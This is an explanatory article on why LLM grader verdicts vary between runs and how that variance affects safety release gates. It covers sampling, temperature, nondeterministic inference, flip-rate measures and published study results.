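# Run-to-run variance of AI model graders and its effect on release decisions

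## What are a model grader and a release gate, and what can change between two runs?

A model grader is a language model that scores another model's answers. Developers use graders because a safety test can produce more text than people have time to read, and because many of the questions have no single correct answer that a program could check for. A release gate is a rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model version passes, fails, or is held for review. A grader can give the same answer different scores in different runs, so a model close to the gate's passing threshold can pass in one run and fail in the next even if the model hasn't changed.

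Many papers call a model grader an LLM (large language model) judge or an autograder. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, compares model graders with code-based checks and human graders. Code-based checks are fast and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Human graders set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. Model graders handle open-ended answers at scale, but they are non-deterministic and need calibration against people. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes using LLM graders to check whether answers are unsafe under its policies. Tamba (2026) notes in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that such a pass or fail verdict may decide whether a deployment goes ahead.

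### From prompts to a decision

Suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose assistant and worries about its advice on medicines. The safety team writes 400 prompts in which users ask about doses. Its one rule is that an answer is defective if it gives a dose for a prescription drug without telling the user to confirm it with a doctor or pharmacist. The company will not release a version with a defect rate above 5%.

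The team first has the target model, the model whose release is at stake, answer each of the 400 prompts once, and stores the answers. Here, an item is one prompt with its stored answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also treats the pair as the item. But *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "test item" for the question alone.

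The grader then reads each item together with the grading instructions. These contain the rule, often as a rubric, which is a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The grader's output on one item in one run is a verdict, here either "acceptable" or "defective". Some graders reach the verdict through a score. For example, Microsoft offers content-safety evaluators that rate the severity of an answer from 0 to 7 and give a written reason. The default threshold is 3, so an answer rated 3 or less passes and one rated higher fails. With that threshold, a change from 0 to 2 between runs doesn't affect the verdict, but a change from 3 to 4 reverses it. Graders can also read more than a single answer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examines safety judges that read the full record of an AI agent's actions alongside a written policy.

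The observed defect rate is the number of defective verdicts divided by the number of items, so 18 defective verdicts on 400 items give a rate of 4.5%. The true defect rate is the share of answers that actually break the rule, which the team does not know unless people label the answers.

Finally, the team compares the observed rate with the limit. At 4.5% the assistant passes, but with 21 defective verdicts, or 5.25%, it would have failed. Real gates can have more parts. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for LLM applications that has five limits. One is a safety pass rate of at least 95%, which amounts to a defect limit of 5%, and the others cover task success, retained context, response time and supporting evidence. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), each metric's mode determines whether a failure is only reported, sends the release to a human reviewer, or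 blocks it, and missing evidence can never lead to a release. Any gate can make two kinds of error. A false pass releases a model whose true defect rate is over the limit, and a false fail blocks one whose true rate is under it.

### A verdict as a weighted coin

Suppose the team sends one stored answer to the same grader a hundred times, with the same instructions. Almost every run will return "defective" if the answer states a dose and mentions no doctor or pharmacist, and "acceptable" if it declines to name a dose. But if the answer gives the usual dose range and ends with "your doctor can tell you more about this medicine", the verdicts may well split, because it is unclear whether that sentence tells the user to confirm the dose.

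Each verdict can be treated as the toss of a weighted coin, where every item has its own probability p that the grader marks it defective in one run. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining a probability distribution over verdicts for a fixed item and a fixed grader configuration. The whole configuration is fixed, including the model checkpoint, the instructions, the sampling settings, the serving system and the program that extracts the verdict. The paper counts an invalid output as a possible outcome, and a release team likewise needs a rule for replies that contain no readable verdict.

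The probability p depends on both the grader and the item. It is not the probability that the answer is defective, since a grader can be consistently wrong. The coin-toss model also assumes that runs are independent. A service breaks this assumption if it stores replies and returns the old one when a request is repeated. Ayyagari (2026) notes in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that such caching can only make a grader look more consistent than it is.

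If a defective verdict counts as 1 and an acceptable one as 0, the variance of a single verdict (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1−p). That is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.001 when p is 0.001 or 0.999. If verdicts on different items are independent, the variance of the number of defective verdicts is the sum of the individual variances. The table shows this sum for one possible make-up of the medicine suite.

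| Kind of item | Items | p (marked defective) | Expected defective verdicts | Variance of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly acceptable | 372 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Borderline, leaning acceptable | 6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Borderline, evenly split | 8 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Borderline, leaning defective | 6 | 0.9 | 5.40 | 0.54 |
| Clearly defective | 8 | 0.999 | 7.99 | 0.01 |
| Whole suite | 400 | | 18.36 | 3.46 |

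The grader returns 18.4 defective verdicts on average, a rate of 4.6%. The standard deviation, the square root of 3.46, is about 1.9 verdicts, or just under half a percentage point. The 20 borderline items are 5% of the suite but account for 89% of the variance. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that over repeated gradings, the verdict never changed on many items and was split almost evenly on others.

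### Flip rate and minority share

Two measures describe how much the grader's verdict on one item varies between runs. The flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree. The minority share is the fraction of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one.

If a grader returns "defective" for an item with probability p = 0.9, two runs both return "defective" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both return "acceptable" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They disagree in the remaining 18% of cases. This is the flip rate, and its general formula is 2p(1−p). The item's minority share is 10%, because one run in ten goes against the usual verdict. The flip rate is about twice the minority share for items whose verdict rarely changes, and both equal 50% when p = 0.5. For a grader with more than two possible outputs, the flip rate is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

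Papers use the name "flip rate" for both measures. Ayyagari compares all pairs of runs on an item and calculates the share that disagree, which estimates 2p(1−p). Yagubyan divides the count of the most common verdict by the number of runs and subtracts the result from one, which gives the minority share. If ten runs on an item split nine to one, nine of the 45 pairs disagree, so the "flip rate" is 20% under the first definition and 10% under the second. (The 20% is an estimate from ten runs; the item's true value is 18% if p is 0.9.) The minority share is biased low when there are few runs. For example, three tosses of a fair coin can split no more evenly than two to one, and the observed minority share averages 25%, while the long-run value is 50%.

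Weng and colleagues use "flip" for a verdict that changes when someone rewords the policy, and "jitter" for disagreement between identical re-runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) uses "flip" for a change in the target model's behavior, such as refusing a request on one run and complying on another. Readers need to check which quantity each figure measures before comparing figures from these papers.

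An average over a whole suite can also mislead. In the medicine suite, the mean flip rate is 1.7% overall but 31% on the borderline items. Ayyagari therefore reports both the share of items whose verdict ever changed and the mean flip rate among those items. The share grows with the number of runs, because an item with p = 0.1 has about a 35% chance of returning ten "acceptable" verdicts in a row and appearing stable.

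### What can differ between two evaluations

Randomness in the grader is only one reason a second evaluation can give a different result. The team could have written a different set of 400 prompts. The target model could have answered the same prompts differently, since language models usually generate text by random sampling. The grader may also have changed because the provider updated its underlying model or someone edited its instructions. Which of these differences affect the result depends on which parts of the evaluation the team repeats.

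| What can differ | Grade the stored answers again | Collect new answers to the same prompts | Write new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | no | no | yes |
| Target model's answers | no | yes | yes |
| Grader's verdicts on a given answer | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader's version or instructions | only if someone changes them | only if someone changes them | only if someone changes them |

Plain re-grading, the first of the three repetitions, changes only the verdicts. Ayyagari generates the answers once and holds them fixed, so all the variation comes from the judge. Collecting new answers mixes two sources of variation. One answer to a prompt may be clear-cut and the next borderline, so p changes with the answer, and the grader's verdict is then random with that probability.

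With the grader's version and instructions held fixed, the variance of the observed defect rate splits into three parts:

Total variance is the sum of the variance from the choice of prompts, the variance from the answers given the prompts, and the variance from the verdicts given the answers.

This is the law of total variance, with the second and third parts averaged over the prompts and answers that could have come up. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a two-part version. "Data noise" comes from which questions ended up in the test, and "prediction noise" comes from the different answers a model gives to a fixed question. Wang stresses that rerunning the same questions, however often, shows only prediction noise. Similarly, if a team re-grades stored answers ten times and the rate barely moves, the team still doesn't know how far new answers or new prompts would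 move it.

Papers also differ in how they name and divide the sources of variation. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses "scrape variance" for variation from collecting the answers again and "eval variance" for variation from running the judges again. *CyclicJudge* (2026) divides the variation among scenarios, generations and judges, but its judge component measures how much judge models differ from one another, which re-running a single grader would never show.

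A change of grader differs from the other three sources because more data does not reduce its effect. Messing distinguishes noise that shrinks with more data from sensitivity to design choices, such as which judge to use and how to word its prompt. If one wording of the medicine rule makes the grader stricter, the grader will be stricter on 40,000 items as well as on 400. For this reason, the International Network advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same whenever they compare models or versions.

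### Variance and bias

Grader variance is random variation in the verdicts when the same grader runs again on the same items. If the probability p that the grader marks the answer ending "your doctor can tell you more about this medicine" as defective is 0.5, a single verdict predicts the next one no better than a guess. But a hundred runs will give about 50 defective verdicts, and that average will change little if the hundred runs are repeated.

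Grader bias is error in the same direction on every run. Suppose six of the stored answers state a dose and end with "this is general information, not medical advice". They break the rule because they don't tell the user to confirm the dose. The grader accepts the line as a sufficient warning in practically every run, so the flip rate on these answers is close to zero even though the verdicts are wrong. If the grader marked the six correctly, the suite would average 6.1% instead of 4.6% and would usually fail. With the bias, it usually passes, and averaging over more runs makes that wrong result more certain.

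Rerunning the grader cannot expose this kind of error, because every run repeats it. To find it, people have to label a sample of the answers and compare their labels with the grader's verdicts. This labeled sample is called a calibration set. The comparison gives the grader's sensitivity (the share of defective answers it marks defective) and its specificity (the share of acceptable answers it marks acceptable).

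Feng and colleagues use an example to show that a consistent grader can still be unreliable. Two judges choose between candidates A and B, and each picks A half the time overall. The first has an even chance of picking A under every wording of its instructions. The second always picks A under half of the wordings and always picks B under the other half. Re-running a single wording reveals the first judge's randomness, but the second judge makes the same choice every time. A team that uses only one wording with the second judge will therefore never see its choice change, even if that choice is wrong.

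Variance and bias can also affect the same item. Suppose the grader marks an acceptable answer defective with probability 0.9. A single run is right one time in ten, but the majority verdict from many runs is almost always wrong.

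## Why does the same grader give different verdicts, and does temperature zero stop it?

A grader's verdicts vary mainly because language models usually generate text by random sampling. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. If "defective" has a 73% chance and "acceptable" has 27%, two runs on the same item will often produce different verdicts.

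### Sampling and temperature

Many services let the user adjust the draw through a setting called temperature, written T. The software divides every score by T before it calculates the probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies the gaps between scores. For a grader with only two possible verdicts, the result depends on d, the gap between their scores:

Probability of the higher-scoring verdict = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

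With d = 1, the higher-scoring verdict has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 99.3% at T = 0.2. The flip rate falls from 39% to 21% and then to 1.3%. Lowering the temperature has much less effect on an item whose two scores are almost equal.

| Gap between the scores (d) | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

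As T approaches zero, d/T grows without limit, so even a tiny gap gives the leading verdict a probability close to 100%. Because d/T is undefined at T = 0, serving software handles that setting by taking the highest-scoring token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it leaves no randomness.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many graders write out their reasons before they give a verdict. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one, so a randomly chosen token early on can change the scores of every token after it.

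The stored answer about medicine ends with "your doctor can tell you more about this medicine". Suppose that in 60% of runs the grader's reasoning opens with "The answer refers the user to a doctor" and then leads to "acceptable" 95% of the time. In the other 40% it opens with "The answer merely mentions a doctor" and leads to "defective" 95% of the time. The overall probability of "defective" is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 41%, and the flip rate is 48%. Some services report the probability of each token, but a team that looked only at the verdict token would usually see 95% confidence, even though the verdicts split 59% to 41% across runs.

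Lowering the temperature affects the grader's opening words as well as its verdict. If these figures hold at T = 1, then at T = 0.2 the first opening appears in 88% of runs and the probability of "defective" drops to about 12%.

Asking for the verdict first prevents this, but the verdict still comes from a random draw. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) told their judges to name the best answer before explaining it, and the choices still varied between runs. Leaving out the reasoning can also make a grader less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SAGE, a benchmark that measures how often a judge's preference between two answers changes when their order is reversed. Without written explanations, this inconsistency generally rose on easy pairs, while on hard pairs it rose for some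 judges and fell slightly for others.

### What still varies at temperature zero

Greedy decoding can still produce different outputs from the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

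The differences begin with rounding. Computers running a model store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the 4s are added first, they make 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in many random orders, it got 102 different totals. A language model's scores come from very long sums, so a change of order shifts them slightly. Under greedy decoding, the shift matters only if two tokens are almost tied for first place.

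The order of addition depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small one, the software splits a sum among several cores to keep them busy, and this changes the rounding. Another common explanation for the changing order is that the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for text generation. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

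The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which no single user can see or control. According to the company, this is the main reason nearly all language model services vary at temperature zero, and it applies to other kinds of processor too. A team with a private server can cause the same effect by sending 400 items at once on Monday and 40 at a time on Tuesday.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar variation in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. SGLang's developers ran the same prompt 50 times in batches of different sizes and got three or four different outputs. Prompts cut from one longer text gave as many as 18 different outputs.

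Longer reasoning gives these small differences more chances to change the output. If each of 300 tokens has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being replaced by a token that was nearly as likely, 26% of runs will depart from the usual text. Most of these departures only change the wording, but on a borderline item one may change the verdict. Tamba found that some borderline safety items still flipped even when greedy decoding was forced.

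Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which can amplify rounding differences. A small routing network sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called "experts". If two experts have almost equal routing scores, a rounding difference can change which one receives the token, and the output then changes by far more than the rounding error. Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch, so other people's requests can affect where a token goes. But routing does not necessarily add randomness of its own. The model in the Feynman test has this design, and its 1,000 texts became identical once Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of addition constant.

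Verdicts can also depend on hardware and software versions. Two types of GPU may each give consistent results that differ slightly from each other. If a provider spreads requests over several kinds of machine, this difference looks like random variation to users. If a team moves its own grader to new GPUs, the verdicts on some nearly tied items may change once and then stay the same. Splitting a model across GPUs adds more sums whose order can vary. LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs but needed more changes for larger groups.

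### Deterministic serving and what it costs

Batch-invariant computation removes the effect of batch size by adding up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that contain long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones). Its matrix multiplication divides the work the same way at every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

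For attention, the company fixed the length of each partial sum. Ordinary software splits the tokens into enough parts to keep the processor busy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 at one time and into a different number of parts at another. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232.

The whole system runs more slowly as a result. On one GPU, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with improved attention code. SGLang's version cut the average slowdown to about 34% with two of the three attention programs that LMSYS tested, and individual tests ranged from 24% to 55%. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Even a 55% slowdown is modest for a grading team, since grading every item a second time adds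 100%.

Support has widened since then. The batch-invariance feature in vLLM, another open-source serving program, at first required Nvidia's H-series or B-series GPUs. It now also supports older Nvidia models and some AMD and Intel processors, and there is a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models in September 2025, but the vLLM developers have since validated their feature on several, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce speed.

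A team should still test its own installation. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that none of several small models was batch invariant with vLLM's first implementation on the machines tested. The work was preliminary and did not include the model for which the developers had reported success. A team can easily copy LMSYS's test by sending one item alone, then among other items in batches of several sizes, and counting the distinct outputs.

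This helps only teams that run an open-weight grader on servers they control, because teams that call a commercial grader cannot change how the provider does its arithmetic.

### Defaults, missing settings and unreadable verdicts

Some graders run at a high temperature because nobody set one. Tamba found that aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute, calls its grader without specifying a temperature or a seed (a number that fixes the random draws). The provider then silently applies its default temperature of 1.0. A team can avoid this by setting the temperature explicitly and recording it with every result.

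Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature to zero. Tamba reports that Anthropic removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A team that upgrades its grader to such a model loses the usual way of reducing variation and has to measure the variation that remains.

A grader can also return a reply with no readable verdict. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, found formatting errors in up to 0.1% of judge replies. At that rate, a run over 400 items has a one in three chance of at least one error. Suppose the medicine suite has 20 defective verdicts on 400 items, exactly 5%, which passes a rule that blocks rates above 5%. If the reply on one acceptable answer is unreadable and the team leaves the item out, the rate becomes 20 out of 399, or 5.01%, and the model fails. It also fails if the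 team counts the unreadable reply as defective.

The team therefore needs to choose its rule before it sees the results. Asking the grader again is reasonable, but at temperature zero the second reply may have the same fault. Repeated attempts can also skew the rate if faulty replies are more common on one kind of answer. The rule also affects measures of consistency. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty put all replies without a choice into a single category and note that this makes their reliability figures upper bounds.

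### How verdicts respond to temperature

Bohacek and colleagues measured the effect on individual items. Their judge scored answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a scale from −10 to +10. It graded 30 answers (ten rejecting, ten neutral and ten sycophantic) five times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 450 calls.

| Temperature | Mean standard deviation of an item's five scores | Median standard deviation | Rank correlation of mean scores with the intended level |
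|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Variation grew about fifteenfold between the lowest and the highest temperature, and it was uneven across answers. At T = 0.5 the median was still zero, so at least half of the answers received the same score all five times. Some variation remained at T = 0. The mean there was 0.07, as it would be if four or five of the 30 answers each had a single score that was one point off.

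The rank correlation, which measures how well the scores put the answers in the intended order, hardly changed. This is unsurprising because the three groups of answers were far apart. Their mean scores in a larger check of the same material were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5, so a one-point error seldom moves an answer past those in another group. But a release gate's threshold may fall in the middle of a cluster of scores, where a one-point error can change many verdicts.

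An earlier study found no consistent trend in reliability as temperature rose above zero. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. They measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which estimates the share of variation in repeated judgments that comes from a common underlying judgment. Its maximum is 1. At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for every judge. Between temperatures 0.25 and 1, it fell from 0.77 to 0.64 for a Gemma model on one set of questions but rose from 0.66 to 0.71 for a Llama model on another.

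The perfect score at temperature zero fits the batch-size explanation, because the researchers ran the judges on their own two GPUs, with no requests from other users. The irregular pattern above zero is weaker evidence, because the sample of questions was small and omega suits numerical scores better than a choice among five unordered letters. The models are also old. The task mattered more than the temperature. When the same judges only had to mark answers right or wrong and could see the correct answer, omega was about 0.99.

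Two larger studies found that temperature made almost no difference. Feng, Wang and colleagues ran two Qwen judges at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On hard pairs, the smaller judge was inconsistent about 38% of the time at every temperature, and the larger one between 40.5% and 41.5%. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' marks for AI agents' tool calls with those of a rule-based program. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, agreement with the program varied by at most 0.6 percentage points for one judge and 0.25 for another. Switching a third judge's written reasoning on or off changed agreement by no more than 0.3 points.

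These results are averages over many items, so random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out, which makes the results compatible with those of Bohacek and colleagues. SAGE has 650 questions with 15 pairs of answers each, and AgentJudgeBench has 3,808 records.

The medicine suite shows how this happens. Suppose its grader gives one-word verdicts and the probabilities set out earlier for its 400 items apply at T = 1. Halving the temperature lowers a probability of 0.1 to 0.012, raises 0.9 to 0.988 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The flip rate on the 12 leaning items falls from 18% to 2.4%. But the expected defect rate moves only from 4.6% to 4.5%, so anyone who recorded only that rate would conclude that temperature had no effect. Across all 400 items, the standard deviation of the number of defective verdicts falls only from 1.9 to 1.5, because the eight evenly split items are as random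 as before.

Feng, Wang and colleagues judged 800 pairs 20 times each and estimated that a single judgment matches the pair's most common one with a probability of at least 97%, so up to 3% of judgments may differ from it. But when they repeated the whole benchmark ten times, the overall inconsistency had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points. Their inconsistency measure also includes position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, which repeats on every run. If the 3% figure holds for the hard pairs, randomness in the two judgments of each pair can explain at most about 6 of the 38 points.

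Stable averages can hide even larger changes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks. A marker who awards the same marks in reverse order gets the mean and spread exactly right but ranks the essays backwards.

### Is temperature zero the right choice?

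At temperature zero, verdicts repeat much more often, so an auditor can come close to reproducing a result, and an engineer who edits the grader's instructions can be more confident that a changed verdict comes from the edit. It also helps on items where one verdict is more likely than the other. If a grader that gives its verdict in one word marks an answer defective 90% of the time at temperature 1, it will return "defective" almost every time at temperature zero.

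On a nearly tied item, however, greedy decoding turns a negligible difference in scores into a fixed verdict. At temperature zero, the medicine suite would have 14 defective verdicts from items that are clearly defective or lean that way, plus zero to eight from the evenly split items. The observed defect rate could therefore fall anywhere from 3.5% to 5.5%, above or below the 5% limit, and then repeat on every run. Ten identical results would look like strong evidence, even though a trivial change to the grader's instructions might have produced a different rate.

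Greedy decoding can also return the less common verdict when the grader reasons first. Suppose the reasoning has three possible openings. The first has a probability of 40% and leads to "acceptable", and the other two have probabilities of 35% and 25% and lead to "defective". Sampled runs return "defective" 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always returns "acceptable" because it picks the most probable opening.

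Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this problem "fixed randomness". In their example, a judge evaluating a medical imaging model happens to miss a serious weakness, and because its settings are deterministic, it misses the weakness every time. Their argument holds for close calls, where repeated runs are as unanimous as on a clear-cut item, so the team can't tell that the verdict was close. But they go too far in treating every deterministic output as a random sample. When one verdict is much more probable than the others, greedy decoding returns the verdict the grader would usually give when sampled.

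Results can be repeatable above temperature zero. SGLang and vLLM both let users combine batch-invariant computation with a seed, so that the same input and seed always give the same output. A team could grade each item at T = 0.7 with ten fixed seeds. If the grader was evenly split on an item, the ten verdicts would usually be mixed, and an auditor with the same software and hardware could reproduce them exactly. If a commercial grader offers no such control, the team can still run it several times and keep every verdict, so that others can see which items were in doubt.

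## How often does a re-run change the verdict on the same answer?

At temperature zero, most graders change between 0% and 10% of their verdicts when they mark the same answers again. The rate depends on the grader and on how many of the answers are borderline. Verdicts on a single borderline answer can split almost evenly across runs. With random sampling switched on, two runs of some graders disagree on a quarter or more of the answers in a test.

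### Safety verdicts

The most extreme safety result comes from aisev, a Japanese evaluation tool whose grader runs at a temperature of 1.0 by default. Tamba made 690 grading calls, using models from two providers and five combinations of sampling settings. At the default temperature, disagreement on single items reached about 50% over 20 identical runs. The worst item split ten to ten if that figure is the share of runs with the minority verdict, but could have split as unevenly as eight to twelve if it is the share of run pairs that disagree. Either way, one verdict on such an item is almost no help in predicting the next.

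Tamba then lowered the temperature to zero and, in some runs, also forced greedy decoding. The verdict still changed on one or two of the seven borderline items. Seven items are too few to estimate a rate, because even if two of them change, the 95% confidence interval is 4% to 71%. The rate also applies only to borderline items. If these make up 5% of a suite, as in the medicine example, and one or two in seven change, then verdicts change on about 1% of the suite at temperature zero.

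Weng and colleagues used many more items to test graders that mark an AI agent's behavior safe or unsafe. To isolate the effect of rewording the policy, they first measured how many verdicts change when the wording stays the same. They ran each item three times at temperature zero and calculated the flip rate. Later they repeated the measurement, tried a second policy, and added a benchmark called ATBench.

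| Grader | Main test | Later repeat | Second policy | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With three runs and two possible verdicts, any item whose verdict changes splits two to one, so two of its three pairs of runs disagree. GPT-5.6-sol's flip rate of 6.3% therefore means its verdict changed on 19 of 200 items, and Claude Haiku's 0.7% means its verdict changed on two of 200. At GPT-5.6-sol's rate, grading the 400 medicine answers a second time would change about 25 verdicts, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the defect rate.

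The main test contained many ambiguous cases. They make up about 10% of ASSEBench, one of the test's two sources, but half of the items the researchers took from it. This probably raised the flip rates but cannot explain all of the instability. GPT-5.4-mini was less stable on the other source, R-Judge, than on ASSEBench, even though R-Judge's records are shorter and more formulaic. It also changed 5.2% of its verdicts on ATBench, where the researchers did not select for ambiguity.

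A flip rate measured under one policy may not hold under another. Claude Haiku was the steadiest grader in the main test but had a flip rate of 7.6% with the second policy, while DeepSeek's rate hardly changed. Rates can also change over time. Gemini's rose from 1.1% to 4.8% in the later repeat, and the researchers note that providers may have updated their models in between. Claude Haiku's rise from 0.7% to 2.3% is weaker evidence of a change because it reflects only seven unstable items instead of two. Using six runs instead of three changed the estimates by at most 0.4 percentage points.

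A grader that rarely changes its verdict on a re-run can still be sensitive to the policy's wording. In the main test, rewriting the policy without altering its meaning changed 7.6% of Gemini's verdicts, in addition to the 1.1% that changed on a re-run with the same wording.

Other safety graders compare two answers instead of marking one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. Each grader had to choose the safer answer or call a tie. At temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. The other eight changed 1.6% or less, and Mistral 8x7B changed none. Larger models were not consistently steadier. Llama 3 70B changed more verdicts than the smaller Llama 3, which changed 0.3%, but Claude 3 Sonnet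 changed fewer than the smaller Haiku.

The overall results changed much less than the individual verdicts. About 131 of the 2,303 verdicts changed (5.7%), but the share of comparisons won by a given model shifted by only 0.5 percentage points under GPT-4 Turbo. Random changes would produce a shift of about this size. If each of the 131 changes is equally likely to favor either side, the typical net difference is the square root of 131, or about 11 verdicts, which is 0.5% of the pairs.

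Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that a changed verdict is not necessarily a fault, because rounding reverses only near ties, where the two answers may be about equally safe. This defense is fair when a tie is an acceptable result, but a release gate that counts each answer as either defective or acceptable doesn't allow ties. The researchers themselves recommend repeating and averaging runs of the less stable graders.

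Their results also show that repeatability is weak evidence of correctness. Mistral 8x7B repeated every verdict, but when the researchers added an apology to one of two identical answers, it rated the apologetic copy safer 40 percentage points more often than the plain one. All 11 graders agreed with the majority of three human raters only 62% to 71% of the time.

Some safety studies report stability only for scores on a whole test. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o looked for unsafe answers among 400 cases that people had labeled. Each grader ran three times in each of four set-ups, with or without the image and with or without a reference answer. The standard deviation was at most 0.03 for both recall (sensitivity) and precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered unsafe.

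A standard deviation of 0.03 in recall leaves room for many changed verdicts. If 100 of the answers are unsafe, the number the grader catches has a standard deviation of three and so a variance of nine. If verdicts on different items are also independent, p(1−p) averages 0.09 across the unsafe answers, where p is the probability that the grader catches a given answer. The flip rate between two runs is twice that average, or 18%. The real rate may be much lower, because 0.03 is an upper limit.

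Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *MTMCS-Bench* that their safety scores are stable and consistent with human judgments. They use GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how safely a model handles conversations whose harmful purpose depends on several messages and an image.

### Graders of general answer quality

Tests of general answer quality give more detail about individual items. Ayyagari ran four graders ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version held constant. The graders compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. Arena-Hard's 500 user prompts gave 5,000 comparisons. The verdict could favor either answer or be a tie, and any change counted as a flip.

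| Grader | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Comparisons that ever changed | Flip rate on those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 14% | 38% |

On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test with 805 prompts, the flip rate was 0.24% for Claude Haiku, 5.3% for Gemini and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

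The graders differ mainly in how many comparisons are unstable, meaning that ten runs don't all give the same verdict. On unstable comparisons, two runs disagree about 34% to 40% of the time, whichever grader is used. This rate would be about 20% if most unstable comparisons had only one differing run in ten, but only 26% of Gemini's did, and half split 3–7 or more evenly. The verdicts on many of them were therefore close to coin tosses. The rate also depends on the number of runs. With only two, it would be 100%, because a comparison would count as unstable only if the two runs disagreed.

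Gemini's overall ranking of the ten models was nearly the same in all ten runs. Its top one, top three and top five never changed, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which were almost equal, swapped places in four runs.

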